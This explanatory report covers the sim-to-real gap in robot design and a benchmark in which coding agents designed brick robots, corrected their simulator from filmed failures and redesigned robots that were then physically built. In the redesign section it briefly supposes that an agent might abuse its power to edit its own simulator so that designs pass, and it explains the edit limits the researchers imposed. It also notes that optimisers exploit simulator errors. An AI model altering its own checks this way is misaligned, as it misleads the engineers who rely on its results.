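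A simulator doesn't have to reproduce all of this. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the gap between simulated and real physics from the gap between a policy's performance in simulation and on the real robot, and only the performance gap has to be small. Engineers can therefore make the simulator more accurate, train a policy that tolerates its errors, or do both. Fitting the simulator to measurements works well for quantities that stay fixed on a given robot, such as the inertia of a joint. Randomising the simulation is better for conditions that vary in use, such as floor friction or lighting. A learned actuator model is worth the effort when nobody can write good equations for the motor, and a learned video model might help when nobody can model the objects either.

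### Fitting the simulator to the robot

System identification means recording how the real robot moves and adjusting the simulator until the simulated robot moves the same way. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) did this for several legged robots, including ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 53 kg. They hung ANYmal in the air, swung its legs at increasing frequencies for about 20 seconds, and recorded the joint angles.

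They then fitted four numbers for each joint: its inertia, a resistance that grows with speed, a constant friction, and an offset in the measured angle. One further number described the delay between a command and the response. For a robot with 12 joints, that makes 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 parameters. An evolutionary search ran 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at a time and looked for the parameters that minimised

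L = (1/T) × Σ |q(real) − q(simulated)|²

which is the squared difference between the real and simulated joint angles, averaged over the T recorded moments. For each robot, the search took 10 to 24 hours on one graphics processor.

ANYmal lost its balance after about three seconds when it ran a policy trained on the unfitted model, and a crane caught it. With a policy trained on the fitted model, it walked steadily at about 0.85 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1. The same method worked on more than ten other robots.

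The fitted model still left out some hardware limits. In a later test, a policy ran at 4 metres per second in simulation but only 3 on the real robot, because the battery supplied at most 32 amps.

*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) describes a method for choosing which motions to record, based on which reveal the most about the unknown parameters. On a four-legged robot and a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, the method gave more accurate tracking than randomising the parameters.

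### Training across randomised physics

In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new values for uncertain quantities, such as mass, friction, delay and lighting, throughout training. If ξ stands for one set of values, the policy learns to maximise its average performance across all of them:

π* = the π that maximises the average of R(b, π, ξ) over ξ

Researchers hope the real world will fall within the range. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces the method to experiments in 2017, in which a system learned only from synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube using an automatic version, which widens the ranges as the policy improves.

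*DexSim2Real* (2026) measures how much of the gap remains. Policies trained with plain randomisation picked and placed objects successfully 93.2% of the time in simulation but 71.5% on the real robot. For stacking, success fell from 88.5% to 58.3%. With automatic randomisation, success on the real robot was 78.2% for picking and placing and 65.1% for stacking. The paper's own method, which uses a foundation model to guide the randomisation ranges, reached 92.3% and 85.7%. It also combines several kinds of sensor, so better ranges may not explain the whole improvement.

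The choice of which features to randomise matters as much as how widely they vary. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the background, lighting or clutter, although varying everything worked best.

Widening the range of training positions eventually stops helping. *AffordSim* (2026) trained policies in simulation to put a banana on a plate, then tested them with real bananas placed within a 10 cm window. The best policy succeeded in 10% of trials when the training positions did not vary, 30% when they varied over 10 cm, 50% over 20 cm and 40% over 30 cm. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so the drop from 50% to 40% is one additional failure, but the 30 cm range also needed more than twice as many demonstrations as the 20 cm range.

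Randomising a robot's own mechanics can also make its policy too cautious, because the policy has to work with many sets of mechanics that the real robot doesn't have. Bjelonic and colleagues varied the ground and applied random pushes, but kept the simulated joints at their fitted settings. ANYmal then walked with straighter legs, using 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance than in their earlier work. The earlier figure came from an older version of ANYmal, so part of the saving may be due to the hardware.

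Another weakness of ordinary randomisation is that each attempt uses only one version of the physics. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead simulate about ten versions of the object side by side, so that the policy learns actions that suit several possible outcomes. Their policies learned to catch objects in simulation and then did so on a real robot without further training.

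### Learning a model of the actuator

Some actuators are too complicated to model with a few parameters. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) worked with a four-jointed arm driven by inflatable artificial muscles that pull on tendons. The muscles' response depends on their recent motion and temperature, and the tendons' friction depends on the arm's position.

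The researchers recorded 2,500 random movements of two seconds each, about 1.4 hours of data. They trained a neural network to predict the torque at each joint from recent joint positions and commands. The arm has no torque sensors, so they passed each predicted torque through an ordinary physics engine and compared the resulting position with the recorded one. The engine still simulated the rigid parts of the arm and any objects, so the team could add a ball or a table without retraining the network.

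The network predicted the arm's motion more accurately than a conventional model with 37 fitted parameters. The team then trained policies entirely in simulation to reach a position, swing a ball on a string into a cup, and return table tennis balls. They tested each policy 100 times on the real arm. The table tennis policy performed as well as an earlier one that had trained on the real robot. For the reaching task, 33 minutes of recordings worked as well as the full set.

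A learned model is reliable only for motions similar to those in its training data. Policies that produced jerky movements did worse on the real arm because the recorded movements were smooth. Heavy loads or contact with the surroundings might cause the same problem. The arm also changed as its tendons stretched and its printed parts deformed, so the researchers had to collect new data periodically.

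Building some known physics into the model can help with unfamiliar motions. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) reports that a purpose-built actuator model predicted torque more accurately than three standard kinds of neural network in five walking tests of a heavy hydraulic robot. A learned model may not be necessary for ordinary electric motors. Bjelonic and colleagues fitted a few parameters for ANYmal and got about the same walking speed as with a neural network that the robot's manufacturer had trained on more data.

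A compromise is to keep the standard motor model and learn only a correction. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (2025) trains a network to add small torques in simulation until the simulated arm follows the real one. Schneider and colleagues adapted this network to predict the whole torque of their artificial muscles, but it failed to capture how the muscles behaved.

### Predicting video instead of computing physics

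A world model learns to predict the result of an action, such as the next camera image. In principle it could simulate cloth, liquids or cluttered kitchens without anyone specifying their physics, because it learns from recordings of them.

Current evidence for testing policies this way is mixed. Jain and colleagues ran several robot policies inside Ctrl-World, an open video model, and had people score the resulting videos. They compared these scores with results from 20 real trials per policy in each of six scenes. The videos often showed unrealistic events when the robot touched an object, and the model's scores put some policies in the wrong order. For each policy, the researchers found the largest real score difference between it and any policy misranked relative to it, then averaged these differences. The average was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, large enough that someone relying on the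 model could choose a clearly worse policy. Other groups have had better results in narrower settings, and this test is a year old, so video models may have improved since.

Developers can retrain a world model on recordings of its contact errors. But Luo and colleagues point out that a model that predicts more accurately can still produce less useful training data. Developers designing a new robot body also have no recordings of it to train the model on.

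### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Jain and colleagues built PolaRiS, a simulator that combines a physics engine with realistic images reconstructed from a short video of the real scene. Creating a new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human effort. Across six scenes, the correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 and was lowest in one scene, at 0.81.

That result depended on first training the policies briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, to adapt them to the simulated images. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies. Libero, a widely used simulated benchmark with hand-made scenes, predicted real performance poorly even after the policies had much more training. Nearly all of them scored 90% to 95% on it, though some did well on the real robot and others did badly.

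*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra training. It also builds scenes from video, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.911 with real ones across seven tasks. When the team tested the same policies in PolaRiS, also without the extra training, the average correlation was more than 0.59 lower. Jain and colleagues consider that training essential, so the comparison shows more about how much PolaRiS depends on it than about how well PolaRiS can perform.

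Simulated and real success rates can correlate strongly even when they differ widely. In SimFoundry's dish-stacking task, three policies succeeded 100%, 100% and 40% of the time on the real robot, but 34%, 64% and 0% in simulation. The correlation was still 0.88. With only three policies, unrelated scores would correlate at least that strongly about one time in six.

The way a policy was trained also affects how far its simulated score can be trusted. Ranawaka and colleagues trained one robot foundation model, π0.5, on either simulated or real demonstrations and tested both versions in both settings:

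| Task | Training demonstrations | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a drawer | Simulated | 60% | 20% |
| Put a marker in a drawer | Real | 20% | 60% |
| Put a cup in a bin | Simulated | 48% | 20% |
| Put a cup in a bin | Real | 4% | 48% |

Each version did best in the setting it had trained in, so a team that relied on the simulator would have picked the worse policy on both tasks. In the most extreme case, a two-armed robot succeeded at the bin task 97% of the time in simulation and never in reality. High correlations for policies trained on real data therefore don't show that a simulator can reliably evaluate policies trained inside it, which are the kind that automated robot design mostly relies on.

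### Why search makes simulator errors worse

A simulator that is occasionally wrong can be good enough for an engineer testing one carefully considered design, but not for a search through thousands of mostly bad designs, because some of the bad ones are likely to pass by mistake.

Suppose a search produces 10,000 designs and 1% of them would really work. The simulator passes 90% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones. It therefore passes 90 of the 100 good designs, but also 495 of the 9,900 bad ones. Only 90 of the 585 passes, about 15%, are real. In general, if p is the share of designs that work, s the share of good designs that pass and f the share of bad designs that pass, then

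share of passes that work = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If the simulator passes only 0.5% of the bad designs, about 50 of them get through, and the share of passing designs that work when built rises to about 65%. The reality gap, measured as the share of passing designs that fail when built, therefore falls from 85% to 35%. Passing more of the good designs would help far less. Even if the simulator passed all of them, only 17% of passing designs would work when built if it still passed 5% of the bad ones.

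If 15% of the robots a team builds work, it has to build 6.5 on average to get one that does. Each RoboBuilder robot takes nearly two hours to build and test, so getting a working one takes about 12 hours. If 65% work, it takes about three hours.

The calculation also assumes that the simulator's errors don't affect which designs the search tries. In practice, an optimiser tends to favour designs whose scores are too high, as in the search by Bohlinger and Peters. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can exploit a simulator's inaccuracies in the same way.

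A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each design's simulated score is its true score plus an independent random error, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. If a design scores above the average, then on average half of its lead is error. As a search tries more designs, the winning score tends to rise, and so does the error in it.

### Bodies that nobody has built

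Calibrating a simulator requires measurements from a real robot, but co-design needs the simulator to be accurate for thousands of bodies that haven't been built. Calibrating it on one robot may not make it accurate for the others.

Fitted parameters often make up for errors elsewhere in the model. When Bjelonic and colleagues fitted a model of a four-legged robot called Tytan, the inertia of one hip joint came out at about four times the value they expected from the motor and its control software. They traced most of the discrepancy to other parts of the model, in particular a thigh that was harder to swing than the design files indicated. The inflated value works well for Tytan, but it includes a correction that would not apply to a robot with a different thigh.

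Measuring parts separately gives numbers that are easier to reuse. On a test bench, the same method estimated the inertia of a single motor to within 2%. But bench tests miss effects that appear only in the assembled robot, such as a frame that bends when two legs push at once. The control policy for a new body may also move the parts faster or load them more heavily than in any of the recordings.

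A team can limit the problem by building a few quite different bodies early, fitting one set of part models to all of them, and keeping the search fairly close to bodies it has tested. It can also add each new kind of failure to the simulator, as the RoboBuilder agents did with the peeling bricks. The correlation studies above don't show whether these steps are enough, because they compared policies on existing robots rather than new bodies.

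### A check to run before trusting a simulated result

Before acting on a simulated result, a team can run four tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. Rerun the winning design with a shorter time step, and with friction, mass and delay varied over plausible ranges. If it passes only at one setting, its success depends on numbers that nobody knows that precisely.
2. Compare the peak torque, speed and current in the run with what the motors and battery can deliver. This would have caught ANYmal's 4 metres per second.
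3. Replay real commands. Record the commands and motion of a real robot that uses the same parts, feed the commands into the simulator, and measure how far the simulated motion drifts from the recording. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the offline replay error, and a large value is a strong sign of a large reality gap.
4. Build a random sample of the designs that passed and count how many fail. Picking only the most promising ones would not measure the simulator's overall reliability.

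The last test is the most informative because it measures the reality gap directly. The alternative is to estimate the false-pass rate by simulating robots already known to fail, but showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5% would require about 600 such robots, with none passing. Even a small sample of builds can distinguish a good simulator from a poor one. If ten passing designs are chosen at random and eight work when built, the true share that work is probably between 44% and 97%. That range is wide, but it rules out the 15% in the example above.

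## Building the design and learning from its failures

Nehme and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built every design that passed in simulation on the main tasks of RoboBuilder, and published the results in November 2026. At the two easier levels, they also gave the agents films of the failures and asked for redesigns.

### The courses and the box of parts

The ten obstacles are a ramp, a wall, a set of steps, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, a row of round bumps, a seesaw and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each has three levels. At higher levels, the obstacle is steeper, wider or taller, and the time limit is shorter.

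Four coding agents each attempted all 30 tasks once: Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. They could choose from 132 types of part and had 30 simulated runs per task. An agent that hadn't passed after those runs got 30 more and could design one type of 3D-printed part and use up to four copies of it. Software rejected designs with overlapping parts, badly spaced gears or axles that could slide out.

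The number of possible robots is enormous. Suppose each new piece can be any of the 132 types, in any of four orientations, at any of ten free places. The number of robots with N pieces is then roughly

(132 × 10 × 4)^N / N!

where dividing by N! removes duplicates that differ only in the order of assembly. For 25 pieces this gives about 10^68, and most of the robots that passed had far more than 25. An agent with 30 runs therefore has to start from a sensible idea.

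### Fifteen simulated passes and no real ones

The first version of the simulator used public data about the parts, and estimates where there were no data. Fifteen early designs passed in simulation, but when the researchers built them all, none crossed its real course in 44 tries. Tyres gripped the boards less than expected, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart, gears lifted out of mesh and loads shifted on slopes.

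Nehme and colleagues then had Opus 5.5 correct the simulator before the main experiment. It asked for simple bench tests, which people carried out with the real parts. To measure friction, they placed a brick on a course board and tilted the board until the brick slid. At that angle θ, gravity's pull along the board equals the most that friction can resist:

mg sin θ = μmg cos θ, so μ = tan θ

The brick slid at 23°, which gives a friction coefficient of 0.42.

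They measured the strength of each joint by hanging bricks or beams from it until it gave way. The friction pin, a peg that joins two beams and resists their turning, surprised them most. It held a torque of about 4.5 newton-millimetres, but the simulator used 24.5. A 10-gram weight hung 46 mm from a real pin is enough to turn it, while the simulated pin would have held the same weight up to 250 mm away. Any design that relied on pins to keep an arm raised would have worked only in simulation.

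Opus 5.5 also compared films of real runs with simulations of the same runs. It added effects missing from the simulator, such as chains that skip teeth, gears that slip and a battery whose voltage drops under load. It kept a change only if the simulator then reproduced the outcomes in the films used for fitting and still matched a separate set of validation films.

The corrected simulator gave the right outcome for 35 of 38 filmed runs, including 9 of the 10 validation runs. These results somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the agent had fitted the simulator to most of the films, and the validation films had influenced which changes it kept. New designs are a harder test because nobody had filmed them when the agent made its corrections.

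### What the agents could design

With the corrected simulator, the agents passed 98% of tasks at the easiest level, 70% at the middle level and 48% at the hardest. Nine of the passes, most of them at the hardest level, needed the printed part.

Nehme and colleagues also tried random search and a genetic algorithm over the full stock of parts. With 30 runs, neither method passed any task. With 300 runs per task, the methods passed three of 20 attempts at the easiest level. They produced only vehicles on wheels or treads, while the agents also tried legs, long arms and trolleys that hang from the rope.

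The comparison shows how many simulated runs an agent can save by starting with some engineering knowledge. It does not show that agents would beat a large evolutionary search. The genetic algorithm had a population of six, so 30 runs gave it only five generations, and the researchers say stronger searches are possible.

That knowledge was not enough without testing. When the researchers asked each model for a design in a single call, with no simulator, the best model passed two of the 30 tasks. With the simulator, the agents took a median of between 8.5 and 12 runs to pass a task. They mostly refined their first idea, and only about 4% of revisions changed the basic concept.

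On average, a new idea improved an agent's best result three to four times as much as a refinement, but agents that tried more ideas did not pass more tasks. Opus 5.5 tried few ideas and passed 57% of its tasks with its first one, while Sonnet 5.5 tried the most ideas and passed the fewest tasks. The most likely explanation is that the stronger agent started with better ideas.

### What worked on the real courses

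A design succeeded if it crossed the real course at least once in up to three tries. Of the 86 designs that passed in simulation, 57 (66%) succeeded, so the reality gap was 34%. That was down from 100% with the public data, although the two figures come from different designs.

The 66% leaves out tasks that the agents never passed in simulation. Counting results out of all 40 attempts at each level gives a better idea of how often an agent can produce a working robot:

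| Level | Passed in simulation (of 40) | Crossed when first built (of 40) | Crossed after at most one redesign (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 39 | 30 | 37 |
| Middle | 28 | 19 | 25 |
| Hardest | 19 | 8 | No redesigns |

At the hardest level, only one in five attempts produced a working robot. Agents found fewer designs that passed than at easier levels, and fewer of those designs succeeded in a real test. Only 19 robots were tested on the hardest real courses, and 42% succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 67%.

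Most failed robots stalled at an edge, fell off, tipped over or got stuck hanging from the rope. The causes included slight asymmetries in assembly, gears pressed too tightly together, flexing frames and parts that worked loose. A simulation of a perfectly assembled robot would miss some of these causes.

Robots with fewer pieces tended to do better. If we pick one successful robot and one failed robot at random, the successful one has fewer pieces about two-thirds of the time. This may be partly because the easier obstacles need simpler robots.

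The agents differed less on the real courses than in simulation:

| Agent | Simulated passes (of 30) | Crossed when first built | Obstacles crossed by one all-purpose robot, simulated / real (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 24 | 15 of 24 | 5 / 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 of 23 | 6 / 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 14 of 23 | 5 / 6 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 16 | 11 of 16 | 3 / 2 |

Opus 5.5 scored 73.9 out of 100 on the benchmark overall, compared with 57.6 for Astra. Much of that lead comes from a separate task in which agents made their robots as fast as possible. The score uses only simulated results, and nobody built the fast versions. When the first builds were tested on real courses, two more of Astra's robots than Opus 5.5's got across, but with only one attempt per task, that difference could easily be luck.

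### One robot for every obstacle

The last column of the table comes from a separate task, in which each agent had 300 simulated runs to design one robot for all ten of the easiest obstacles. The robot had a 3D-printed frame and used a different motor program for each course. The agents had passed nine or ten of these obstacles when they tackled them separately, but none of their all-purpose robots crossed more than six.

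The requirements conflict. The robot needs a high chassis for the bumps, a narrow one for the bridge, a long reach for the wall and a light body that can hang from the rope. Designing a household robot poses a similar problem, because features that help with one chore can get in the way of another.

Nehme and colleagues tried dividing the work among ten specialist agents, one per obstacle, with another agent combining their designs. Working separately, specialists running GPT-6 Astra solved nine obstacles, but the combined robot crossed only seven in simulation, failing at the rope and the U-turn. The first version of this arrangement reduced Opus 5.5's score from five obstacles to two, but a revised version raised it to seven. Sonnet 5.5 never got beyond three. Each version ran only once, so Astra's gain of one obstacle is weak evidence.

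### From a filmed failure to a rebuilt robot

Opus 5.5's robot for the middle level of the bumps course had spoked wheels. It crossed the course in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against one of the ridges and it got no further.

The agent received the films, the simulation and a tool that showed both at matching moments. After comparing the two runs, it concluded that the simulated ridges were too grippy and lowered the friction coefficient between hard plastic and the ridges from 0.387 to 0.30.

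If all of a robot's weight rests on driven wheels, the steepest slope it can climb without slipping has an angle whose tangent is the friction coefficient, μ. Lowering μ from 0.387 to 0.30 reduces that angle from about 21° to 17°.

An agent could easily abuse the freedom to edit its own simulator, so the researchers set limits. The agent could change at most two existing parameters, add one more and alter up to 150 lines of code. It could not write a rule for a particular course or design. The change also had to make the old robot fail in simulation the same way it had failed on film, which the new friction value did.

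Opus 5.5 then replaced the wheels with "whegs", which are hubs with rotating legs instead of a rim, and used worm gears to drive them, giving up a lot of speed for more torque. The redesign had to pass the normal simulated test, then at least three of five more runs that randomly varied the motors and any quantities the agent had marked as uncertain. The researchers built the redesigned robot, and it made the crossing.

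### How much the films helped

At the two easier levels, 49 of the 67 designs that passed in simulation (73%) crossed when first built. After one round of redesign, 62 of the 67 tasks (93%) had a robot that crossed. The figure was 100% for Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A second attempt could produce much of this gain even without any learning from the films. If every new design had an independent 73% chance of crossing, the chance that at least one of two would cross is

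1 − 0.27² ≈ 93%

which is the observed result. However, the redesigns were for tasks on which a robot had already failed, and these were probably harder than average. Doing as well on them as on the full set suggests that the films helped. To measure how much, some agents would have to redesign their robots knowing only that they had failed, and Nehme and colleagues did not run that comparison.

The changes the agents made also suggest that they used the films. They usually replaced the mechanism when a robot had failed partway across, and all seven of these new mechanisms crossed. They usually adjusted the existing machine when it had barely started, and five of seven such redesigns crossed. The value of correcting the simulator is less clear, because the researchers did not separate its effect from the effect of simply watching the failure. Each correction also changed just one agent's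 copy of the simulator to match one failure, and nobody checked it against the other films.

### What a physical build costs

The team built 135 robots in about 240 hours of assembly, repair and testing, or 1.8 hours each. It estimated these times from its pace on one 125-piece robot.

| Purpose | Robots | Hours of work | Hours per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the simulator | 26 | 27 | 1.0 |
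| Testing the agents' designs | 87 | 156 | 1.8 |
| Testing the all-purpose robots on ten courses each | 4 | 23 | 5.8 |
| Testing redesigns | 18 | 35 | 1.9 |

Printers also ran for about 106 hours, mostly without needing anyone's attention.

Counting the time spent on robots that failed, building and testing took about 2.7 hours per successful design. Redesigning failed robots took about 2.5 hours per success, so under these conditions repairing a failure took about as long as getting a new design to work. Correcting the simulator took 27 hours of hands-on work, but this is done only once, and later designs can use the corrected simulator.

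The agents made 16,427 simulated runs, about 122 for every robot that people built. Most of those runs were for lighter and faster versions that were never built. The main tasks alone had about 41 runs for every robot built. The simulations covered 12,774 different robots, and building them all at 1.8 hours each would have taken one person about 11 years of full-time work.

The agents spent about 250 hours designing robots for the main tasks, or roughly two hours per task, which is close to the time needed to build and test a robot. But a team can run many copies of an agent at once, while it needs another person for each extra robot it builds and tests in parallel.

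Agents could reduce assembly work by designing robots that are easier to build. The median passing design had 2.6 times as many pieces as the one with the fewest for the same task. Cutting the median robot from 114 pieces to 44 would save about 50 minutes of assembly. None of the tasks rewarded ease of assembly, so the agents had no incentive to design for it.

### How far the results extend beyond brick robots

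Snap-together parts make repairs easy, because someone can press a broken joint back together. The robots were also small and slow, so a fall did little damage. A full-size robot may need machined parts and careful wiring, and its failures can be dangerous.

Adding sensors could raise the success rate, because a robot that detected a slipping wheel might have recovered from some of the failures. But the agents would also have more to design, including a policy that uses the readings, and the simulation could differ from reality in more ways.

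A robot needed only one success in three tries to pass, so one that crosses 30% of the time would pass about two times in three. The rule made little difference at the easier levels, where 127 of 188 tries succeeded. Since the failed robots never crossed, the successful ones must have crossed in roughly 86% to 95% of their tries.

The researchers built each design only once, so they could not tell a fragile design from a badly assembled one. They also built only designs that had passed in simulation, so the experiment cannot show how many of the rejected designs, if any, would have worked.

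### Printed robots without a return path

Several other projects have built working machines from AI-generated designs, but most build only a few of their best designs and then stop. *Text2Robot* (Ringel, Charlick and colleagues, 2024) began with a short description such as "frog" or "bug". A commercial AI model generated a three-dimensional shape from it, and people discarded shapes that were broken or lopsided or didn't have four legs. Software then cut each leg at a shoulder and a knee, made room for eight motors and a battery, and produced variants with different leg lengths and joint directions.

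An evolutionary search then improved the bodies, training a walking policy for each one. The researchers built four of the resulting robots. Each took about a day to manufacture and minutes to assemble, and all four walked.

The researchers say the system can go from text to a walking robot within a day, but that probably doesn't include a full search on one processor. Training took a few minutes per robot, and each generation added 100 new robots. At three minutes each, 20 generations would take about 100 hours, so a team would need several processors or a much shorter search to finish in a day.

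The real test was also limited, because the robots replayed joint movements from simulation at a target speed of 0.1 metres per second without adjusting to what happened on the floor. It showed that the bodies could carry their own weight and make the movements, but not that the policies would cope with a push or a slippery surface. The results did not lead to new bodies, though Kingery (2025), in *Want to 3D Print a Walking Robot?*, reports that the team was considering adding sensors so that later robots could climb stairs and avoid moving obstacles.

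Newer language models can design the parts in greater detail. In October 2026, Li, He and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to design a small gorilla robot (*Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*). They supplied a picture, the tasks, models of the available motors and examples of correct assembly. They then ran 23 checks for problems such as blocked screws, weak sections and overloaded motors. GPT-6 Astra's design passed 15, while those from the three older models passed between four and six. The test covered only one design per model, but the gap is large.

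Even the best design had faults that people had to correct before printing the parts and fitting eight small motors. The robot then walked and waved, using policies trained only in simulation. It drew power from an external supply and took commands from a separate computer, so it didn't have to carry the weight of a battery and processor.

RoboForge, a system that teaches robots to move, learns from its failures in simulation. An agent writes a reference motion and a reward, trains a policy to follow the motion, and watches the result. If the robot falls, the agent can change the motion, the reward or both, and it gets up to three training attempts per task. In one case, a simulated gorilla lost its balance during a handstand, so the agent had it fold its legs inward before turning upside down. The agent doesn't change the robot's body, so it would not correct a short arm or a weak motor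 that caused a failure.

### Robots that build and test their successors

The idea of automatically building robot designs and learning from the results is much older than language models. The robots that Lipson and Pollack evolved in 2000 were 3D-printed, but people still had to assemble them and add the motors, according to *Toward Growing Robots*. Later projects automated more of that work.

Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, used a robot arm to build small robots by gluing together wooden and motorised cubes. A list of one to five "genes" specified how the arm should turn the partly built robot, which cube to add and where, and how to run the cube's motor if it had one. The arm carried the finished robot to a test area, where a camera measured how far it moved, and an evolutionary algorithm used the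 results to produce the next generation.

Each of five experiments ran for ten generations of ten robots, with no simulation of how they would move. About 96% of builds succeeded. The average speed of the three fastest robots rose by 44% to 139% across the experiments. In one, it went from 2.8 to 6.7 cm per second.

According to the University of Cambridge's *On the origin of (robot) species*, designing, building and testing each robot took about ten minutes. At that pace, an experiment with 100 robots takes about 17 hours. People still had to take the robots apart and scrape off the glue. Fumiya Iida, who led the work, suggested using simulation to choose the most promising candidates for real tests. RoboBuilder does essentially this.

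Testing physical robots avoids simulator errors, but evolution needs many tests, and more complicated robots take longer to build. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) concludes that evolution without simulation remains too expensive for all but the simplest robots.

Automating assembly also restricts which robots a search can produce. Brodbeck and colleagues' arm could lift no more than 550 grams and could add a cube only on top, and the unfinished robot had to stay upright without support at every stage. In the last experiment, people steadied the unfinished robots by hand. The range of body shapes increased, and successful new ones were still appearing in the final generation.

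*Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a more ambitious system. A printer made a plastic skeleton, and a robot arm inserted the processor and battery, clipped on wheels, sensors and joints, and plugged in the cables. The team wanted to evolve robots of almost any shape, but the arm could not assemble many of the shapes, and others would have overloaded the electronics.

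Discarding or repairing these designs made the population less varied and evolution much worse at finding useful bodies. Angus and colleagues point out that a more accurate physics engine would not solve this problem, because a design can move perfectly in simulation and still be impossible for the arm to build. They offer the project as a source of lessons rather than as a system to copy.

An arm that assembled RoboBuilder's robots would face similar limits. In the median passing design, parts already in place blocked the direct path for 20 later pieces. A person can tilt the robot or loosen a part to work around the obstruction. For an assembly arm, the agents would probably have to make access to each joint a design requirement from the start.

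## Collecting data to train the robot

A newly built robot still needs a policy. Language models learned to write from text that was already online, but nobody has recorded robot movements on anything like that scale. Robotics companies therefore have to collect most of their training data themselves or find a substitute.

### Why robots have no equivalent of internet text

A language model can train on ordinary text without labels, because it learns by predicting each word from the words before it, and the text already contains the right answer. Video of people cooking or mending things is also plentiful, but it doesn't include the commands a robot would need to do the same. A clip of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard they grip the lid, and a human hand has more joints than most robot grippers.

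Recordings from robots include the commands that moved them, but they accumulate slowly. A robot that records ten actions a second produces 3.6 billion actions in 100,000 hours, most almost identical to the one before, while language models train on trillions of words. A recording is also more useful for training the robot that made it than for training any other. According to *Humanoid Everyday* (2025), existing datasets come mainly from fixed arms or wheeled robots with simple grippers, so they contain little of the whole-body movement that a humanoid needs.

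### What a useful record contains

Suppose an operator teaches an arm to put a cup on a shelf. Several times a second, the computer should save an observation o(t), made up of the camera images, joint angles and force readings, and the action a(t) that the operator commanded at that moment. It should also save the instruction, g, and whether the cup ended up on the shelf. Behaviour cloning then adjusts the policy π to minimise

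Σ |π(o(t), g) − a(t)|²

which is the squared difference between the policy's actions and the operator's, added up over the recording. Human video has no a(t), so developers have to estimate it, usually from the movement of the hands.

Force readings distinguish a firm grip from a light touch that looks the same on camera. Recording whether each attempt succeeded lets developers leave failures out of imitation learning, or use them as low-reward examples in reinforcement learning. The sensors' clocks also have to be synchronised. If the images lag by 50 milliseconds while the gripper moves at half a metre per second, each image shows the gripper 2.5 cm behind its true position.

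Some datasets of human activity add some of the measurements that plain video lacks. *EgoDex* (2025) pairs 829 hours of first-person video with the 3D position of every joint in both hands, recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset across 194 tabletop tasks. Human Archive, which sells training data, adds touch sensors, motion sensors and stereo video, and says it collects more than 2,000 hours a week.

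### Where the data comes from

Companies have chosen different sources of training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Physical Intelligence, Google DeepMind and the humanoid maker Figure as building on models already trained on images and text. 1X starts from a model that generates video, Skild AI from simulations of many robot bodies, and Generalist AI from recordings of real physical work. Figure has since switched to video of people.

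| Source | Main costs | Match with the robot | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Operators and robots | Same body, real forces | Usually laboratories or a few sites |
| Hand-held grippers | Operators and a simple tool | Same gripper, but a human arm moves it | Anywhere a person can carry the tool |
| First-person human video | Payments to contributors, filtering | Real objects, but human hands and usually no forces | Very broad |
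| Simulation | Computing, building scenes | Same body, approximate contact | As broad as the available scenes |
| Autonomous practice | Robots, resets, supervision | Same body, real forces | Tasks the robot can already do some of the time |
| Deployed fleets | Little extra if the work pays for the robots | Same body, real forces | Customers' sites, often repetitive |

Teleoperation gives the closest match, but hardware and safety limits confine it to laboratories, as Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*. A hand-held gripper avoids this problem. A person carries a copy of the robot's gripper with a camera attached, and software works out the gripper's path from the images. However, the robot's own arm may not be able to follow that path.

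First-person video is the easiest of the real-world sources to expand. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to film themselves doing chores and jobs. Four months after a quiet launch, it had 44,000 weekly users and was receiving 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,200 hours a day. For comparison, the dataset behind the BeingBeyond Team's *Being-H0.5* (2026), which mixes human and robot recordings with image and text data, has just over 35,000 hours in total.

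The recordings are also varied, with 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments in every 1,000 hours of Index. Software removes poor recordings and near-duplicates, and people check samples for attempts to cheat the filters. Figure does not say what share of the uploads is kept.

By then, contributors had earned $15 million. If they had uploaded 43,200 hours a day for all four months, that would be about $3 per hour of recording. Uploads presumably started much lower, so the actual rate was higher. Filtering, staff and rejected recordings further raise the cost of each usable hour.

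### What 100,000 hours of teleoperation would cost

Claru AI, a company that sells first-person video and so competes with teleoperation, puts the price of a teleoperation rig at $5,000 to $50,000. The estimate below uses the top of that range. Its other inputs are assumptions, chosen to be easy to change:

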